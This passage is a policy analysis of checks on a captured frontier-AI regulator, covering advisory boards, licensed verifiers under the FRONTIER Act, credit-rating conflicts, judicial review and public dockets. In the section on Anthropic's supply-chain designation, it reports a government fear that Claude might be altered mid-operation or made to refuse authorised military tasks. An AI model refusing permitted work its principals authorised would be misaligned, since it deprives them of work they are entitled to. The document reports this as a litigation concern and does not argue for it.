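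Two studies counted how often the FDA departs from its advisory committees' recommendations, and they differ on whether it is usually stricter or more lenient when it does. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined meetings on drugs, devices and other products from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA departed from 22% of recommendations. In three quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. Daval and colleagues (2023) looked only at prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and found that the FDA eventually approved 97% of new drugs after a favourable vote but refused only 67% after an unfavourable one, so most of these departures were towards approval. Part of the difference may come from timing, since a drug that the FDA first refuses and then approves two years later can count as either a departure or an agreement.

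If an honest agency overrules a third of unfavourable votes, one approval against a committee's advice is weak evidence of capture, but a run of them is stronger evidence. Suppose a board opposes six models in a year. An authority that normally overrules the board a third of the time would approve at least five of them by chance in only about 2% of such years.

The FDA's best-known departure from its advisory committee's view was its approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. In November 2020, ten of the committee's 11 voting members said that Biogen's one favourable trial was not enough to show that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 because it reduced a protein in the brain, a justification the agency had not asked the committee to consider. Three committee members resigned. In December 2022, congressional investigators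 reported that FDA staff had held calls and meetings with Biogen without recording them, and had written the committee's briefing document jointly with the company. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

The committee did not stop the approval, but its vote made it clear to everyone that something unusual had happened. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later restricted payment for the drug. An AI board could help in the same way if states, foreign regulators or large customers were willing to act on its opinion.

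The FDA also decides when to consult its advisory committees. According to Daval and colleagues, its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. A 2007 law requires the agency to refer each new active ingredient to a committee or explain why it did not, but a short explanation is enough. A captured AI authority with the same discretion would not convene its board for the models it wanted to favour.

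### Boards the government can shrink or empty

Congress dealt with that problem in nuclear power. In June 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned the Atomic Energy Commission that nobody yet knew enough to be sure a proposed reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and did not publish the warning. The next year Congress established the committee by law, required it to review every application for a power reactor, and required its reports to be public. The Detroit reactor partly melted down in 1966, without serious harm to the public.

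The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which appoints its members. In one of his executive orders of May 23, 2025, President Trump told the commission to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the statute requires, and to concentrate its reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". Supporters could reasonably say that the committee spent too long on familiar designs. The order could not abolish the committee or its duty to review applications, because only Congress can change the statute. But it could reduce how much work goes into each review, since a two-page opinion would meet the legal duty just as a thorough one would.

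The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was easier to disable. It reviews whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy, and it can choose its own subjects. In January 2014 it reported that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis. It also said it knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the following year. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the board's three Democrats, which left one Republican and an empty seat. The board needs three members for a quorum, so it could no longer start new reviews or issue reports as a board, although its staff could continue existing work.

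A government can also keep a board but replace its members. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccine use, and named eight new ones two days later. Replacing the members may be worse than leaving the board empty, because an authority can cite the new members' agreement as independent support.

The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of the developers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model should be subject to the Act's stricter rules but is not. The panel must give the facts and reasons for its suspicion. The Commission may then investigate the model, after informing a board of representatives from the member states.

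Unlike an FDA committee, the panel can raise a concern without waiting for the regulator to ask. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. But the Commission chooses the experts and may decline to act on their alerts, which the Act does not require it to publish. The protection comes mainly from the member states, since 27 governments are unlikely to all want the same alert suppressed. The panel can warn about a dangerous model that the AI Office has ignored, but the Act gives it no equivalent alert for a safe model that the office has wrongly restricted.

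### Who licenses, hires and reads the verifiers

A board comments on evidence that someone else has collected. Under the FRONTIER Act, private companies or nonprofits would collect much of it. The text of the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out how independent verification organisations (IVOs) would work:

1. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses the IVOs. An applicant submits its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications, and the Under Secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
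2. Each very large developer picks a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same moment. It assesses whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks.
4. The developer has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.
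5. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days.

Sending reports to the developer and the government at the same time is useful because the developer cannot soften them before the government reads them. State attorneys general may also sign up to receive them.

The bill is weak on how IVOs are paid and when the requirement to hire one begins. It requires the developer to "retain" its IVO, which in practice means choosing and paying it. For the separate annual audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the bill forbids any payment that depends on the results and bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other. It has no such rules for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. Developers that already qualify as very large must hire an IVO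 starting one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take a client, so an Under Secretary who licensed none would keep the system from starting.

Every year the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would tell two congressional committees how many IVOs held licences, whether they could meet demand, how independent they were of the AI industry and what threatened that independence. The president cannot dismiss the GAO's head, so a captured Commerce Department could not easily suppress a finding that every IVO depended on one or two labs. However, the GAO could not revoke a licence, and the bill does not require it to retest the models.

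Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised bill still relies on IVOs. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill also lets states add their own requirements for third-party auditing and verification, which the July version would have prohibited. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a bill that Massachusetts legislators are negotiating, which would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. If that bill passes, a lenient federal IVO would not be the only outside reviewer of the largest labs.

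### The auditors due by December 31

The six companies in the White House accord are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, without waiting for Congress. Stan reports that the September accord included the pledge but set no date.

Nobody licenses these auditors, and each company hires its own. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 for work that ends in 2028. The pledge still has some value, because an auditor may find a problem the company missed, and a company that hires nobody will look bad. But it gives the government little evidence for deciding on any particular model.

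The standards that auditors apply may also come from the companies. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. American stockbrokers already have one, which writes rules, examines firms and fines them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Without a strong public supervisor, an AI version would let the companies write the standards as well as hire the auditors.

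### The case for competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest argument for private regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the skill and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that write their own rules answer to nobody. Under their plan, the government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve it. Every developer must buy regulation from one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that misses the target.

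Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A developer certified by a licensed private body is protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If the government revokes a body's licence for tolerating reckless behaviour, the developers that body certified lose this protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a body with a reputation for being lax.

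Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and says it takes no money from frontier labs, backed the FRONTIER Act. Irwin reports that many supporters expect a government agency to be too slow and too exposed to politics to do the testing itself. Their concern about politics is reasonable, because a White House that can order a federal laboratory to change its findings has less direct control over a private firm's employees.

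Hadfield and Clark's plan depends on whether the government can tell if a private regulator has met its target. That is feasible for common accidents but very hard for catastrophes. If a lax regulator approved models with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of five years without one would be about 95%. During those years, the lax regulator would look as good as a careful one, and cheaper. The government would have to judge regulators by their methods, but the Institute for Security and Technology warned that third-party audits of frontier AI rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist.

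Irwin also found that too few people have the skills a demanding system needs, and training more may take longer than many expect. With only about five very large developers as clients, the market may support just two or three IVOs that recruit from the labs they assess. That would leave little of the competition that private governance needs.

### What happened when issuers paid for credit ratings

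Credit-rating agencies are the usual example cited against letting companies pay their own examiners. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the grades, but around 1970 the agencies began charging the companies that sell the bonds. Regulators also used the grades in their rules on what banks and insurers could hold, so a company often needed a good grade to sell its bonds at all.

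Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the grades the two agencies gave the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than Standard & Poor's. The difference disappeared once both charged issuers, because Standard & Poor's had raised its grades, mainly for bonds that brought larger fees or had weaker credit.

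Competition did not solve this problem. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious rival, the older agencies' grades rose and became worse at predicting default. An issuer with three agencies to choose from could ask each for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006. Some of those failures came from bad data and bad models, including the assumption that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once.

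An IVO would face more pressure from any one client than Moody's did, because the IVO might have only one other client. Section 5 of the July bill does not prevent a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one. However, every IVO report would go straight to the government under the bill, whereas an issuer could hide an unfavourable preliminary credit rating.

### Assignment, pooled fees, liability and loss of licence

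The government could assign verifiers instead of letting developers choose them, which removes the reward for leniency. In a field experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when they were randomly assigned and centrally paid. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 to create a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities, but the final law asked the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it. If one of five IVOs is lax, a developer that can choose will hire that one, while a public lottery would assign it only 20% of the time. The lottery would make no difference if a captured Under Secretary licensed only lax IVOs. An official who could assign IVOs by hand could send the harshest one to a developer the president disliked.

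Pooled fees would keep an IVO from relying on the developer it inspects for payment. Every developer would pay into a fund according to its size, and the fund would pay IVOs a fixed rate. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies, is already funded roughly this way, through a fee spread across those companies. Its funding doesn't depend on any one company, but it does depend on the government, because the SEC approves its budget and appoints its members. A fund also needs a legal duty to pay on time, or a hostile official could deprive an honest IVO of income by delaying its payments.

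Liability would make IVOs pay for careless work, but the July bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without immunity, a small firm might refuse to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. When Congress made rating agencies liable as experts in 2010 for ratings in the official documents for new securities, the agencies refused to let issuers print the ratings. To keep part of the bond market open, the SEC had to waive its own requirement for them within days.

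Ordinary liability would also be a weaker deterrent than it seems. Suppose an IVO has $50 million in assets and earns $20 million a year from a developer, whose contract it would lose by reporting a fault. If it stays silent, there is a 2% chance of a disaster that leads to a successful lawsuit. Even if the court awards $10 billion, the IVO's expected loss is only $1 million, because it can lose no more than its assets. With compulsory insurance of $1 billion, the expected payout would be $20 million, giving the insurer a strong reason to inspect the IVO's work before setting a price.

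The bill's main sanction is loss of licence. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if an IVO loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan, uses obsolete methods or verifies models whose risks were not acceptably controlled. An IVO can avoid revocation on the last ground by showing that it reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This defence works against the incentive to be lenient with developers who pay the IVO's fees, because an IVO protects itself by reporting more problems, including doubtful ones.

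In a tiny market, though, the threat to revoke a licence may not be credible. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its conviction over Enron, leaving four large firms to audit most big American companies. Regulators have since had reason to avoid losing another. If three IVOs served five labs, revoking one licence could leave two labs with no one to assess them.

A faction could exploit that. Suppose an IVO clears the models of a lab that has criticised the president, and the Under Secretary revokes the IVO's licence for using "obsolete" methods. The lab must then find another licensed IVO or risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and other IVOs may hesitate to clear its models for fear of losing their own licences. The Under Secretary may also order extra assessments at any time, for reasons as broad as monitoring "significant changes in risk".

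### If the licensing office is captured

A licensed verifier protects the public much better from a weak or overworked authority than from a captured one. In the July bill, the Under Secretary controls the licences and the conflict-of-interest rules, and settles disputes over the developer's redactions. Anyone who controls both that official and the Commerce Secretary can therefore influence the IVOs without bribing them, so even separately owned IVOs could all fail for the same reason.

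A board survives this better if its statute includes appointments by several people, including congressional leaders of both parties; a duty to review every frontier model; evidence that comes directly from developers and verifiers; and a right to publish without the authority's permission. The safeguards committee has the duty to review but not the independent appointments, and the privacy board's experience is a reason to let a single remaining member publish. In the earlier model with 10% of the risk shared, the chance that one captor controls both the authority and such a board, and so can keep a bad finding quiet, is about 0.053, compared with 0.2 for controlling the authority alone. The captured authority could still approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one over the board's objections.

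Private verifiers could become nearly as durable if the federal office lost its monopoly on licences. A state that required its own assessments could license an IVO that Commerce had rejected, and the IVO would report to state officials with their own legal powers. The revised FRONTIER Act permits this. Congress could also make the duty to hire a verifier begin on a fixed date, and let state-licensed IVOs do the work if the Under Secretary had approved none by then.

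## Judicial review of approvals and refusals

A federal court can set aside an approval authority's decision, while a board or verifier can only object to it. Federal judges also serve for life, so a president who has dismissed commissioners and emptied boards cannot dismiss the judge hearing the case. But judges can act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case.

### How a court reviews an agency's decision

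The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs most lawsuits against federal agencies. Anyone harmed by an agency's final action may sue, unless another statute bars review. The judge reviews the agency's administrative record, the material officials had before them when they decided, and does not hold a trial on whether a model is safe. The agency can defend its decision only with the reasons it gave at the time. If the Commerce Department blocked a model over a hacking test, its lawyers could not later justify the order by citing biological risks.

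The usual test is whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said an agency fails this test if it does any of the following:

- relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider;
- ignores an important part of the problem;
- gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence;
- reaches a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expert judgment.

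Judges defer to agencies on technical questions. If two competent teams disagree about a test result, the authority may follow either one as long as it explains its choice. Judges may therefore uphold a captured official's decision if the official gives a plausible explanation for it.

An agency that loses in court usually has to decide again, and it may reach the same result for better reasons. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott found in a 1990 study that challengers won major changes in about 40% of the cases that courts sent back. Judges often also cancel, or vacate, the original decision. If a judge vacates a suspension under a law like the FRONTIER Act, the developer can sell its model again, but vacating a refusal under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act leaves the developer with an undecided application and no licence.

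In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must find the best reading of an ambiguous statute themselves, though they may consider the agency's view. Since *Chevron* in 1984, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading. If a statute let the Commerce Department block models that posed an "imminent" catastrophic risk, a judge would decide what "imminent" meant but still defer to the department's findings about what the model could do.

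This makes it harder for a captured authority to stretch its powers against a critic or to read its duties so narrowly that it never has to act. It also gives an honest authority less room to adapt old wording to new technology, unless Congress expressly lets it define a term.

### The Plan B cases

Courts have twice found political interference in the approval of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive. The FDA approved it for prescription use in 1999. Medical and public health groups petitioned in February 2001 for sale without a prescription, and the manufacturer applied for the same change in 2003. Outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour that December, but the FDA refused in May 2004.

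A group of women and advocacy organisations sued in January 2005. The court let their lawyers question FDA officials under oath, which judges rarely permit without strong signs of bad faith. In *Tummino v. Torti* (March 2009), Judge Edward Korman, a federal district judge in Brooklyn, found that the FDA had acted in bad faith and under political pressure. A 2005 investigation by the Government Accountability Office had already found several departures from normal procedure:

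- The officials who would normally have signed the decision disagreed with it and did not sign.
- Senior managers were unusually involved, and staff gave conflicting accounts of whether they had decided before the reviews were finished.
- The refusal depended on a novel argument about the maturity of younger teenagers.
- It was the only application of its kind between 1994 and 2004 that the FDA refused after its advisers had recommended approval.

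Korman also found that the FDA had twice acted on Plan B only to help an acting commissioner win Senate confirmation. By then the FDA allowed adults to buy the drug without a prescription. Korman ordered it to let 17-year-olds do the same within 30 days and to reconsider the petition for everyone younger.

The FDA denied that petition in December 2011, days after Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, overruled its commissioner on a similar application. In *Tummino v. Hamburg* (April 2013), Korman called Sebelius's decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". This time he ordered the FDA to remove the age limits instead of sending the matter back for another decision. The government dropped its appeal in June, and the FDA approved a version for all ages that month. More than 12 years had passed since the petition, under one Republican and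 one Democratic president.

Korman could recognise the abnormal steps because the FDA had decades of similar decisions for comparison. A new AI authority would have no such record, so a judge would need written procedures that specify who signs a decision and which tests must come before it.

The manufacturer did not bring the case. A company that needs the regulator's goodwill for its next product may prefer to wait, and a frontier lab might do the same.

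### Who can challenge a wrongful approval

The Constitution requires a plaintiff in federal court to have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A developer whose model the authority has blocked has lost money and can nearly always show such an injury. People exposed to a dangerous model have more trouble showing one.

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's decisions to loosen its rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the doctors lacked standing because they neither prescribed nor took the drug, and the harms they predicted were too speculative or too remote from the FDA's decisions. The Court also rejected the argument that someone must always be able to sue.

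Suppose a wrongly approved model raised each American's yearly risk of dying in an engineered pandemic by one in a million. In a population of about 340 million, that would mean about 340 expected deaths a year. But each plaintiff could show only a one-in-a-million risk, which a judge might well consider too small or too uncertain to sue over. A rival developer could perhaps sue over lost sales, though it might not want a precedent that made its own approvals harder.

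An authority's failure to act is even harder to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injections, and it refused. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. When a licensing authority approves a model, someone with standing could challenge the approval. But under a law like the FRONTIER Act, a captured Commerce Secretary could choose not to issue an order, which would probably leave courts nothing to review. A private verifier's favourable report would not be an agency action either.

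Suppose judges correct half of the wrongful decisions that reach them, every refused developer sues, and a plaintiff with standing challenges only one wrongful approval in ten. The courts would then correct 50% of wrongful refusals but only 5% of wrongful approvals, so they would protect much better against a hostile faction than against a lax regulator. This imbalance could also affect an honest authority, because officials who dislike losing in court have a reason to approve doubtful models.

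### Citizen suits and a public advocate

Congress can reduce this imbalance but probably can't remove it. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters, and sue the EPA when it fails to perform a mandatory duty. A similar AI law could let people sue if the authority approved a model without running a required test. But in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs in citizen suits still need a concrete injury of their own.

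Some outsiders can show a financial injury. In the *State Farm* case, car insurers successfully challenged the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. If verifiers or developers had to carry insurance against catastrophes, their insurers might have the money and the standing to challenge a reckless approval. States can also sometimes sue over harm to their own property or budgets.

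A public advocate would represent people who cannot sue for themselves. Many American states have an official who does this for electricity customers and can appeal pricing decisions. A federal advocate for AI approvals would need access to the test results, including classified ones, and staff who could assess them. The advocate would also need standing in federal court. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the advocate or order an appeal dropped.

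The constitutional standing rules do not apply in a specialised tribunal outside the regular federal courts, so Congress could avoid the standing problem by letting the advocate appeal to one. Congress could also give state attorneys general the same right, so that the president could not stop every appeal by dismissing one person.

### Export controls and other security exceptions

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. A company therefore cannot ask a judge to overturn an export order as arbitrary and capricious. It can still claim that the order violates the Constitution, and courts interpreting an earlier export law also allowed claims that officials had exceeded their statutory powers, but both kinds of claim are hard to win.

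Weak evidence alone was therefore not a ground for overturning the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic would have had to show something like retaliation for its speech, a denial of fair procedure, or a clear misuse of the statute. It would have been more natural to argue that the government had exaggerated the danger, but the law excludes that kind of review. Anthropic negotiated with the government instead.

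Generous appeal rights in an approval law would do little to protect developers if officials could use export controls instead. The July FRONTIER Act partly prevented this by making its own procedure the only one for restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk, but an official might avoid that procedure by citing a different kind of danger. The Center for American Progress proposes letting courts review any restriction on an AI model, whatever legal authority officials use, and suggests that Congress might also be able to override such restrictions. That would protect developers better, although security agencies would fear delays and leaks.

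A president's own decisions are also hard to challenge. The APA does not cover the president, and in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) the Supreme Court refused to review a president's decision to close a naval shipyard. According to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, two D.C. Circuit panels have since treated *Dalton* as a broad limit on review. If Congress wants courts to be able to check the final decision on a model, it should therefore assign that decision to an agency.

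### Two rulings on Anthropic's designation

In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology trade association, explains that Anthropic had to challenge his use of one statute in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

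Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and gave final judgment for Anthropic on August 27, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Besides retaliation, she found procedural problems much like those in the Plan B cases. Hegseth had announced the result before his department assessed the risk. Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the assessment, although the department's rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence. He finished it one business day after the announcement.

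The government's explanation also changed. In a declaration on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from future updates. The statute required officials to consider less drastic measures, but the record contained no evidence that they had seriously done so.

The government asked Lin to send the designation back without cancelling it. Courts sometimes do this when an agency has made only a procedural mistake or when cancellation would be very disruptive. Lin refused because the errors were substantive and the government had shown no harm during the five months her earlier order was in force.

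Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group aligned with Trump, agreed that officials should not be able to end judicial review by invoking national security. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

The Washington court gave that concern more weight. At the May hearing, two of the three judges asked whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). On September 25 the same two, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion of Claude, while Karen Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised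 (Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)).

Part of the difference came from the statutes. The California law concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the Washington law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a system. The Washington majority held that manipulation did not require a bad motive. Henderson thought Congress had meant only deceptive, hostile acts, and warned that a contractor could now count as a security risk for enforcing its contract. Frazier (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026) also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose.

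All the judges interpreted the law for themselves, as *Loper Bright* requires, so an agency can still win without *Chevron* deference. Deference to an agency's view of the facts may matter more. According to CCIA, the Washington majority said national security assessments deserve "more deference". Lin thought that even the greatest deference could not justify a decision made without any stated reason to expect sabotage.

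The two rulings also show how a faction benefits from having several legal tools. If it can act against a developer under two different laws, and each action has an independent 50% chance of surviving in court, the chance that at least one survives is 75%.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the petition by the latest reports in November. Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal against Lin's temporary order was also still pending in October.

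Congress may settle part of the dispute before the courts do. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the California hearing, a defence bill would forbid the government from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

### Whether a ruling can come in time

The Anthropic cases moved quickly by the standards of American courts, and the Plan B case was unusually slow.

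| Case | Court's decision or final result | Time after the lawsuit began |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, California | Temporary order against the government | 17 days |
| Anthropic, Washington | Refusal to suspend the exclusion | 30 days |
| Anthropic, California | Final judgment | 171 days |
| Anthropic, Washington | Decision by three judges | 200 days |
| Plan B | First order to widen access | 4 years, 2 months |
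| Plan B | FDA approval for all ages | 8 years, 5 months |

While these cases were pending, Anthropic announced Mythos in April and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A developer that waits 171 days for a judgment may win the right to sell a model that its customers no longer want. Its best hope is a temporary order. In deciding whether to grant one, the judge considers the developer's chance of winning, the harm from waiting, the balance of hardships and the public interest. The judge may decide the last two on security grounds. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Claude's exclusion after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a conflict.

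The ordinary APA rules would apply to orders under any of the three bills in Congress, except where the bill provided otherwise. The July FRONTIER Act requires a written finding for a final order, which would give a judge something specific to examine. But a 45-day provisional order and the 90-day final order that followed it would last 135 days in total, and would probably expire before a final judgment. The judge might then dismiss the case because no order remained to overturn, though courts make exceptions for short restrictions that are likely to recur.

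Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, a developer could challenge a refusal. If Commerce never answered, the developer could ask a court to order a decision, but judges often tolerate long administrative delays and normally would not order an approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, emergency halts would probably be the hardest cases, because a judge would have to decide quickly whether to let a supposedly dangerous model back on the market.

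Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to win in court before it could take a model off sale, so a dangerous model could stay on sale while the judge considered the evidence. The draft also would not help if the department were captured and never brought a case.

A compromise would let Commerce block a model at once, but for only 14 days unless a judge extended the order. Federal courts already use that limit for emergency orders they issue without hearing the other side. The judge would need technical advisers and access to classified test results. Even then, two weeks may be too short to repeat a difficult test, so judges would extend some orders based on incomplete evidence.

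### Whether courts have restrained capture

In "Capture Theory and the Courts: 1967–1983" (1997), the legal scholar Thomas Merrill argued that fear of industry capture led American judges in those years to demand fuller explanations from agencies and open the courts to more public-interest groups. Many judges later lost confidence that courts could do better than the agencies they supervised, and became less assertive. Merrill did not measure whether capture fell.

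A broadcasting case shows what the more assertive approach could achieve. In the 1960s, Black residents and a church group opposed renewing the licence of WLBT, a Mississippi television station that favoured segregation. The Federal Communications Commission said that viewers had no standing and renewed the licence for a year. In 1966, the appeals court in Washington ruled that viewers could take part. The commission renewed the licence again, and the court cancelled that renewal in 1969. The challenge to a lax approval succeeded, but it took five years and depended on judges willing to hear the viewers.

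In "Courts and Regulatory Capture", a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's 2014 book, the legal scholar Elizabeth Magill saw judicial review as a possible but incomplete check on capture. Judges ask whether an agency followed the law and explained itself, not whether an industry controls it. They can therefore uphold a captured agency's decision if it is well explained, and overturn an honest decision because the explanation was poor. Companies can also afford to bring more cases than public-interest groups, and the threat of litigation may persuade an agency to treat them leniently.

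Presidents appoint judges as well as agency heads, so courts are not completely free of the influences that affect agencies. In a 2008 study of arbitrariness review, Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein found that Republican appointees were more likely to strike down liberal agency decisions, while Democratic appointees were more likely to strike down conservative ones. Of the judges in the Anthropic cases, President Biden appointed Lin, and President Trump appointed both members of the Washington majority. But Henderson, who dissented, is also a Republican appointee, and a president cannot remove any of these judges over their rulings.

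## Public dockets, published reasons and disclosure

Courts review an agency's decision only when someone sues, but if the agency publishes its file on the decision, known as the docket, rivals, scientists, journalists and legislators can examine it without a lawsuit.

Most readers of a public docket would look for similar cases that the authority decided differently. Suppose it approves a model that failed two of ten safety tests, and a month later refuses another lab's model that failed the same two. Either decision might look reasonable on its own. A reader with both files can ask what justified the difference, and an honest authority should have recorded an answer, perhaps that the first lab had fixed the faults. Readers couldn't make this comparison if the authority published only its approvals.

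### What a model's docket would hold

| Item | What a reader could check |
|---|---|
| The criteria in force when the developer applied | Whether officials changed the rules for this model |
| Test results, with the model version and the name of each tester | Whether the evidence supports the decision |
| Staff reviews, including dissents | Whether managers overruled their specialists |
| A log of contacts with companies, rivals, legislators and the White House | Who asked for what, and when |
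| Conditions of release and any promises by the developer | Whether officials extracted concessions unrelated to the danger |
| The decision, its date, its reasons and the official who signed it | Whether the reasons match the tests |

A docket like this would have answered most of what members of Congress asked about the unpublished reasons for suspending Claude Fable 5.

### What the FDA publishes after an approval

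The FDA already publishes much of this for the drugs it approves, including its letters to the company and the reviews by its doctors, statisticians and other specialists. Documents posted after it approved aducanumab showed that its statisticians had disagreed with the decision.

Outside researchers use these packages to check both companies and the agency. *Methods for the Drug Effectiveness Review Project* describes how reviewers compare the trials in the FDA's files with those in medical journals to find trials that a company never published. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* used the packages to compare drugs approved in the mid-1990s, the mid-2000s and the mid-2010s. The share of approved uses that were supported by at least two main trials fell from about 81% to about 53%. The packages let outsiders see and debate this decline, which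 may reflect pressure from industry but may also reflect more drugs for rare diseases and the faster routes to approval that Congress created.

### The FDA's refusal letters

Until 2025 the FDA published very little about drugs it had refused. It treated a refusal, and often the existence of the application, as the company's confidential information, so companies could choose what to tell investors and patients. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 refusal letters with the companies' press releases. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, the releases mentioned 93 of the agency's 687 reasons. Companies disclosed even less when the FDA judged an application too deficient to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that applicants had announced 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons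 in them.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 refusal letters for drugs it had later approved. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that most of these letters were already in the approval packages. The FDA made a bigger change in September, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly.

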